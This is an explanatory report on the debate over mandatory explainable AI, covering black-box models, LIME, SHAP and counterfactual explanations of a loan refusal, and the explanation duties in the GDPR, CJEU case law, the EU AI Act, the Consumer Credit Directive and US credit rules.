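# Objections to Mandatory Explainable AI

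## What is explainable AI, and who would have to explain what to whom?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, such as why a program refused a loan or marked a scan as suspicious. It grew out of the expert systems of the 1970s. Programmers wrote the rules for those systems by hand, so a system could answer a "why" question by printing the rules it had applied. Modern AI systems mostly learn their rules from data, and these can be too numerous and complex for anyone to read.

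Several laws now impose a duty to explain an AI system or its output to a user, an affected person or a regulator. Lawyers interpret several other laws as implying the same duty. Critics' objections range from the technical to the philosophical, and some critics want a stricter law.

Sources disagree on even the basic terms. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. The paper notes that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. In this report, "interpretable" describes only models, and "explanation" covers any account of what a model did.

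### How a model becomes a black box

*Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) starts with a model that anyone can follow. A program takes last year's house sales and finds the straight line that best fits price against floor area. It then predicts the price of a new house by reading the line at that house's floor area. If a prediction looks odd, a person can check the line and the sales behind it.

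A neural network replaces the line with layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the sum crosses a threshold. The weights give mostly wrong answers at first, so the training program compares each output with the right answer and adjusts all the weights and thresholds slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole data set until accuracy stops improving. Nobody chooses the final weights, and a given unit may not respond to anything a person would recognise. Mostowy gives the example of a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, two middle layers of 16 units and 10 outputs. Even this network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

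A model's size is only part of what makes it hard to understand. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) sets a modest test for understanding a model, which is whether a person can work out in their head what output a given input would produce. A person can usually do this with a linear credit model, because every extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by the same amount. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may grow or shrink, reverse at some income levels, jump at an arbitrary point, and depend on hundreds of other variables.

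Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if the vendor published it. Publishing a large neural network would do little to help people understand it.

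A readable rule doesn't always make sense. For example, a lender's model might dock points from applications typed in capital letters. Everyone can see the rule, and it may even predict default, but no one can explain why it would. Selbst and Barocas treat this as a separate problem from complexity, and they think most laws and most technical work address only complexity.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

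Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 1 and approves those that reach 0.50. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000, has made two late payments and has held the same job for four years. The network returns 0.46 and the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could keep its black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. One common type is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. If the average applicant scores 0.60, the attribution has to account for a gap of 0.14. It might assign −0.11 to the debts, −0.06 to the late payments and +0.03 to the steady job. LIME and SHAP, the best-known attribution methods, typically get these numbers by running the model on altered versions of the application.

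Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change: "If you had owed £9,500 instead of £12,000, the bank would have approved the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements because they don't require describing the model's internals. Usually many counterfactuals are true at once. A higher income might also have changed the bank's decision, for example, so someone has to choose which change to report. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, taking into account what the person can change.

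Alternatively, the bank could scrap the network for an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to follow its actual calculation. A scorecard is the classic case:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points | 30 |
| Income of £25,000 or more | +20 |
| Three years or more in the current job | +10 |
| Debts above 35% of income | −8 |
| Each late payment in the past two years | −3 |

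The applicant gets 46 points against a pass mark of 50. Anyone with the card can redo the sum and see that lower debts would have raised the total to 54 and a clean payment record would have raised it to 52, so either would have been enough. The single counterfactual above covers only the debts.

But the scorecard is a different model, not a description of the network. It could have passed this applicant even if the two models were equally accurate across all applicants. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

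Scorecards need not be crude or handmade. Rudin reproduces one that predicts re-arrest within three years of release. A machine-learning algorithm chose its items and points. It has five yes-or-no items about age and past arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. Totals run from −1 to 4, corresponding to estimated risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

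Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse: faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the model did, and plausibility, or how reasonable it seems to a person.

In the loan example, suppose the network responds mainly to the applicant's postcode and hardly at all to debt. If indebted applicants cluster in certain postcodes, a simpler model built to imitate the network could reproduce most of its scores from debt alone, and the bank would tell the applicant that the application failed because of debt. The applicant would probably believe this explanation, which would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the network's reliance on postcode, which a discrimination lawyer would want to know about. Rerunning the network with lower debts would expose the mistake in this case, since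 the score would barely change, but an applicant cannot run the bank's model.

Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so scores can differ by race even if COMPAS never uses it. A stand-in model can therefore predict another model's outputs well and still rely on factors that the original never uses.

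Faithfulness alone is not enough. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that a printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but useless. They add that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point, but only one explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Asking people which explanation looks right cannot identify the faithful one because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how to validate faithfulness is still an open problem.

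Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. They also conclude that when a developer calls a model "inherently interpretable", that claim needs testing like any other. Some researchers made the claim about attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, and later work cast doubt on it.

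### One decision or the whole model

All the explanations of the network's score so far are local, meaning that they concern one applicant. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. FICO, the company behind the most familiar US credit scores, gives one when it states that payment history makes up 35% of a score, amounts owed 30% and length of credit history 15%. A refused applicant can learn little about their own case from those figures. Someone with a spotless payment record and heavy debts is held back by the amounts owed, even though payment history carries more weight in general. The scorecard provides both kinds of explanation, since the blank card describes the whole model and the filled-in card explains the decision.

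### Three duties, three audiences

"The AI must be explainable" can refer to at least three obligations. They fall on the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. In the loan case, the deployer is the bank, and the provider may be a software company that the applicant has never heard of.

The first duty is to give reasons to the decision subject, the person the bank is deciding about. The second is to make the system intelligible to the professional who works with it. A loan officer looking at 0.46 needs to know what the number means and when to distrust it, for instance when the applicant is self-employed and the training data contained few such applicants. The third is to document the system for a regulator, who cares less about this applicant than about the data, the design and the error rates.

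Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, find all three duties in the European Union's AI Act and conclude that they require different kinds of explanation. On their reading, the affected person should get a short, local explanation after the decision. The technical file should be global, detailed and prepared beforehand, but it need not be short. Professionals need some of both. A method that satisfies one duty can therefore be useless for another.

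The duties also depend on one another. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that, under the AI Act, the deployer could use the provider's documentation to build its explanation to the person affected. If that documentation is thin, a deployer such as a bank will have little to pass on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite evidence that this is already a problem. In a UK survey, half the financial firms responding only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

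### What explanations are supposed to achieve

Different people want different things from an explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder, who asks whether the system works as intended, with the person the decision is about, who asks "Am I being treated fairly?"

For builders and auditors, the main purpose of explanation is to find errors and bias. Mostowy describes an image-recognition network that won a competition before researchers discovered that it identified boats by the water around them, trains by their tracks and horses by a copyright watermark. Its accuracy scores had not revealed this. Finding such faults is probably the least controversial use of explanation, and it does not require explaining anything to applicants.

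Decision subjects may want to contest a decision, or challenge it as wrong. The applicant might show that one of the two late payments was the bank's error. Recourse instead means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time, for example by paying off £2,500. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals to serve both aims as well as general understanding. Selbst and Barocas think the real benefit is recourse, and they note that Wachter and colleagues concede that contesting a decision probably requires knowing the logic behind it. They add that advice on how to pass takes the rule as given and moves responsibility for a bad outcome from the designer to the applicant.

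Another aim is warranted trust, which means that people should rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can support this without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Users would quickly learn which answers to accept and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model.

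The last purpose is respect for the person. On this view, deciding someone's fate without giving reasons is an indignity even when the decision is correct. Selbst and Barocas cite Kafka's *The Trial* as the popular image of this. They accept that explanation has this inherent value, but they doubt that a lawmaker can determine from it which kind of explanation to require, or that it automatically outweighs accuracy.

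### Three kinds of objection

Critics of mandatory explanation often appear as one camp. Their arguments support quite different laws.

Some critics argue that current explanation methods fail. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post-hoc explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, fear that vague legal demands will turn governance into box-ticking. If they are right, regulators should stop accepting post-hoc explanations as compliance, at least until better ones exist. Regulators could still require reasons from an interpretable model such as a scorecard. Rudin goes further and suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations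 that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The stricter rule would demand more of a bank than a duty to send out a SHAP chart.

Others object that requiring explanations sacrifices too much accuracy, is too expensive, or keeps too many useful systems off the market. The loss of accuracy is disputed. Mostowy treats a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a general property of AI models, while Rudin calls it a myth for the kind of structured data that lenders hold. The objection has no force where a good explanation brings few of these drawbacks. If the drawbacks are serious, the remedy is a narrower duty, with exemptions where better performance justifies them and other safeguards in place of the explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean this way. They would let banks use hard-to-explain models that perform better, but where such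 models help set a bank's capital requirements, they suggest limiting them to certain types of risk or setting a minimum for the results.

The most radical claim is that nobody owes the applicant an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases the supposed right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to achieve its goals than the alternatives. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Better or cheaper methods of explanation would not fully answer this objection. If they are right, lawmakers should drop the individual entitlement and secure fair and accurate decisions by other means. The regulator's file could still be justified, because it serves the public interest in catching bad systems and does not depend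 on a debt to the applicant. Selbst and Barocas, who value explanation, want such a file to record how developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

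## What explanations do laws require today?

An objection to mandatory explanation may not apply if the law requires less than the critic assumes. Banks in Dublin and Denver have different duties to the loan applicants they refuse, but neither has to publish its model or replace it with an interpretable one. EU law imposes several overlapping duties, some of which courts have only recently interpreted. US federal law imposes an older, narrower duty that applies to credit.

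### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone who asks must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked when they obtain the data.

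Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 of the GDPR contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argue that the GDPR gives people a right to be informed about an automated system but no right to an explanation of their own case. They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can write in advance, from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision, which can only be given afterwards. Legislators considered putting a right to the second kind into the binding text but left it in a non-binding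 recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so they can only concern the system in general. Article 15 repeats their wording, and Wachter and her colleagues conclude that it must mean the same thing.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that this person needs it to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. The argument from timing is also weaker for Article 15, since people can invoke that article after a decision as well as before.

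Courts also disagreed about what explanations the law requires. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the general weights a system gives each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An adviser to the EU's highest court, by contrast, wanted companies to disclose both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result.

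### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes an automated decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not know how it was calculated. As Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, the ruling left open how much the agency has to disclose.

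The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which included that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. They considered the agency's information sufficient, although it had added nothing since losing the case. The information also appeared to be false, because the score that the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing.

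A Vienna court then appointed an expert to say what information CK should get. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check the agency's answer, the expert also wanted her to get a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

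The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must concisely and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real profiling differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

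This suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt helped propose in 2017, the same year they denied that the right existed. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. A bank would break the rule if it cited an applicant's debts when its network had based the decision on the postcode.

The CJEU ruled that companies must give information they consider a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. It found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because the law excluded access as a rule whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. American courts were more accommodating to the vendor of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. According to Górski, they accepted the tool's secrecy in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*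 (2016) because the defendant's sentence had a separate rationale.

The right still covers only some decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt its effectiveness, partly because the GDPR's rules apply only to "solely" automated decisions. If a loan officer reads the network's 0.46, considers the rest of the file and makes up their own mind, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22. *SCHUFA* narrows this exception, since an officer who nearly always follows the score draws strongly on it. Oxford Law Blogs (January 2026) described proposals to simplify Article 22, so legislators may change the rule.

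### A broader right for borrowers

EU law now lets applicants for consumer loans request an explanation even when a loan officer is involved in the assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, not only those based "solely" on it. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

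The directive also limits what a lender may consider. As Górski notes, Article 18(3) requires relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A lender that lowered applicants' scores for typing in capital letters could explain its rule perfectly and still have trouble showing that it was lawful. Explanation helps here because someone can judge the lender's reason against a separate standard.

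### The AI Act, and what the delay moved

The AI Act's explanation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with a system. The provider must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover its capabilities, its limitations and how to read its results. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it. These duties are qualified. For example, the instructions need to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". Article 11 separately requires a technical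 file for regulators, which Sovrano and colleagues describe as covering the system's design, logic, parameters and performance.

Article 86 is the provision that gives rights to the decision subject. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer owes this explanation, and a human decision-maker's involvement does not remove the duty. But the right has several limits:

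- It covers Annex III systems only, and not those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose hospital uses a high-risk scan reader approved as a medical device would usually have to look elsewhere.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

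Górski concludes from the last limit that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but a sole trader who borrows for business is not a consumer under the directive and might still need Article 86. In either case, the wording focuses on the decision more than on the model. A bank could arguably comply by stating that software scored the application, an officer confirmed the result, and debts and late payments were the main reasons.

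Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were running late, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Article 113* by the compliance company Holistic AI, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper people have had the right it grants since August 2026.

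In practice, claimants probably have to wait. Article 86 applies to decisions based on a "high-risk" system, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the right as taking practical effect on the new date, 2 December 2027. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name. The wording allows both readings, though a bank would be unwise to ignore a request on the assumption that the right has no effect yet.

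### American reasons for refusal

US lenders have had to give reasons for adverse credit decisions for about half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons when a creditor takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

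The unusually detailed official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary also offers ways to find the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average. For the scorecard applicant with 46 points, these would probably be debts and late payments. Another method uses the average for all applicants instead, much as some feature attributions do, and the two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

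Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but the lender must disclose the real factor even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. Someone refused credit for typing in capitals would be entitled to know that, but not why capitals predict default. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs argues that such notices also make lenders less likely to discriminate, because they know they must give reasons.

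The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, applied it to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders could not just tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form, a checklist of common reasons, if the real reason was not listed. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop should give more detail than "purchasing history".

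In May 2025, the bureau withdrew Circular 2022-03, its clearest statement about black-box models. A circular can only interpret the law, so the statute and the requirement for specific reasons still apply. A lender that sends false reasons because it cannot understand its model still risks violating them.

The federal Act covers credit, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant. Some states have gone further. California's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must, on request, explain the system's logic so that the person can understand how it processed their data to produce an output about them. The business must also state the outcome and how it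 used the output, but it may withhold trade secrets. The rules have less effect on loans because California's privacy act exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how much the AI system contributed and what data it used. The state has replaced that law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and has adopted rules that businesses have complained about.

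### Reasons, information and technical explainability

These laws differ in what they require and in who receives it:

| Provision | Recipient | Required content | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Loan applicant | Specific principal reasons | Reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subject | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | Reasons and information |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Loan applicant | Logic, risks and effects of the processing | Reasons and information |
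| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decision subject | Procedure and principles actually applied | Information |
| California's rules | Decision subject | Logic, outcome and use of the output | Information |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Professional user | Means of interpreting the output | Technical explainability |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Regulator | Design, logic, parameters and performance | Technical documentation |

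Only the AI Act's duties on providers directly concern the technical properties of the system. The other duties don't specify how to produce an explanation, but they can still create a technical problem. A lender that uses a scorecard can take the principal reasons for a decision directly from it, while one that uses a neural network needs some method of finding them. If that method doesn't accurately reflect how the network reached its decision, the letter to the applicant will give false reasons.

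Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, concludes that the GDPR and the AI Act can work only with interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations are approximations with no guarantee of accuracy. That goes too far for the GDPR, because the CJEU suggested a statement of how different data would have changed the result. Such a statement need not be an approximation, since the bank can check it by rerunning the actual model. The argument has more force against a feature attribution that a lender uses to pick principal reasons. Rerunning the model can't directly show that debts were responsible for 0.11 of the gap, because that number depends on how the attribution method divides the gap among factors.

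### Are the texts too vague to follow?

The EU texts support Chung and colleagues' fear that vague demands will lead to box-ticking. Górski lists what the "logic" of a credit assessment might include: the fact that the lender used AI, the system's place in the lender's procedure, the input data, the general effect of each factor, its effect in this case, the name of the algorithm, or the full mathematics. A bank could offer almost any of these in good faith. Górski expects many banks to explain as little as the law and the technology allow, and argues that the right should include a legal justification of the decision as well as a technical account.

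This uncertainty can delay explanations for years. CK had a final court decision in October 2019, but the CJEU did not rule on what kind of explanation the agency owed her until February 2025. Its ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* now applies across the EU, so a company can no longer claim not to know whether a formula, a claim of secrecy or a reference to the model's complexity is enough. Legislators often use broad words such as "reasonable" and leave courts to work out the details in this way.

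There is no comparable ruling on Article 86 of the AI Act, so Sovrano and colleagues tried to turn its wording into requirements that an engineer could use. A legal expert on the team went through the Act and marked which properties an explanation needs under each provision. For Article 86, the explanation must name every factor that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, be short, and have some resistance to manipulation. Completeness, meaning coverage of the model's whole rationale, is required for the technical file but not for the decision subject.

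The team then rated ten widely used explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings from the literature, and the researchers revised every one. A formula divides each rating by five, gives partial requirements half the weight of mandatory ones, and averages the results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. SHAP came first for Article 86, averaging 0.80 from scores of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. It also led for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical file, with 0.76. Raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings.

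Anchors, a method that finds short if-then rules, came second for Article 86 with an overall score of 0.68, even though it received the lowest possible rating for stability, which the study marks as mandatory. Its perfect rating for brevity made up the difference. This is a weakness in the scoring, because laws do not normally let a company offset a breach of one requirement by doing very well on another. The scale also gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks altogether. By the same formula, LIME would score 0.40 despite being rated 1 or 2 on everything except brevity. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores compare methods with one another and do not prove compliance.

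The exercise answers part of the objection, because it shows that lawyers and engineers can derive a usable checklist from the Act. They cannot, however, derive a passing score. Article 86 does not mention faithfulness or stability, let alone set a minimum for either, and scoring the methods cannot supply one. Until a regulator or court sets a minimum, a deployer can choose the best available method and still not know whether it complies.

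The vagueness objection is strongest against Article 86 and the new credit directive. It has been weaker against the GDPR since 2025, and it has little force against Regulation B, whose commentary specifies which reasons are unacceptable and how lenders should select better ones. Lawmakers who find the European texts too vague could copy that approach and keep the duty to explain.

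## Do explanations of a black-box model show how it reached its output?

A lender that scores applicants with a neural network may use LIME or SHAP to produce its stated reasons. Whether the numbers they produce show how the network reached a score depends on how the two methods calculate them.

### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks almost straight close up. Take the applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000, has made two late payments and scored 0.46. LIME explains the score in five steps:

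1. It makes many altered copies of the application, perhaps one with debts of £11,200 and another with three late payments.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the score.
3. It counts copies that closely resemble the real application more heavily than the rest.
4. It finds the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that best reproduces those scores.
5. It reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

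The formula might show that every extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.016. Paying off £2,500 would then add 0.04, just enough to reach the pass mark of 0.50.

These figures describe the formula, so they hold for the network only where the two behave alike. If the network's score jumps once debts fall below £10,000, a formula fitted to debts between £11,000 and £13,000 will miss the jump. Someone has to decide how much the altered copies should differ from the original application, and nothing in the application determines the right amount.

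Two nearly identical applicants can also receive quite different explanations for the same score. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, regards this instability as unavoidable when a simple function replaces a complex one, and thinks such an explanation is worse than none where an institution has to treat like cases alike. That depends on whether the instability comes from the network or from the explanation method. If the network itself responds to debt very differently at £12,000 and £12,100, a faithful explanation should change too. The method is at fault only when the network behaves the same way around both applicants.

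### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a reference case, such as an average applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values. The change in the score after each switch is that input's marginal contribution. This contribution can depend on which inputs have already switched, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

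Three inputs have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so the software usually works from a sample of them. SHAP also tends to average over many reference cases from the training data. When Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested the method on tables of data in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, they used 100 reference cases and 500 combinations of inputs for each explanation.

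SHAP's attributions always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average reference score, as they did in the loan example, but LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular value.

Neither method can show how the network calculated its output, because both use only inputs and outputs. Two programs that give the same score to every possible application will have the same SHAP values, however differently they calculate the score. For many legal purposes this doesn't matter. A discrimination lawyer wants to know whether the postcode affected the score, and cares little about which layer of the network used it.

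### One decision, two sets of reasons

A model with two inputs shows how much an explanation can depend on the reference case. Each input is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is (1,1), so the output is 1.

| Reference case | Order of switching | Credit to first input | Credit to second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | First, then second | 0 | 1 |
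| (0,0) | Second, then first | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | Average of both orders | ½ | ½ |
| (1,0) | Either order | 0 | 1 |

When the starting point is (0,0), the input that switches last gets all the credit, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. When the starting point is (1,0), the first input already has its final value, so the second gets all the credit.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with both a short credit history and high debts. An explanation that compares a refused applicant with someone who has neither problem attributes the refusal equally to the applicant's history and debts. If the comparison is instead with someone who has a short history but low debts, the explanation attributes the refusal to the debts alone. Both calculations are correct, yet the lender's letter to the applicant would give different reasons for the same decision depending on which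 comparison was used.

Lenders face this choice when they explain refusals. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure uses a version of SHAP with a single approved profile as the reference. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, although other profiles are allowed. Shanklin and colleagues' argument would favour a profile close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the two methods in the commentary on Regulation B makes a similar comparison, and the other compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The law can therefore partly settle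 the choice of reference, which the mathematics does not determine.

Fixing the reference case does not settle how to score inputs that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

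Looking at one change at a time causes the opposite problem. If the lender instead refuses anyone with a short history or high debts, an applicant with both problems would still fail after fixing one, so neither factor appears to matter on its own. SHAP, measured from (0,0), still gives each factor half the credit, as it did under the first rule. It therefore gives the same values whether or not fixing one problem would get the applicant approved.

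### Must a useful explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin's 2019 argument against explaining black boxes applies to any explanation method. If an explanation matched the network on every possible application and was simple enough to read, the bank could discard the network and use the explanation to make its decisions. So if the bank still needs the network, a readable explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the reader usually cannot tell where. If an explanation is right for nine applicants in ten, none of the ten can be sure that it is right for them. Rudin proposes using an interpretable model instead, but the argument's validity does not depend on that proposal.

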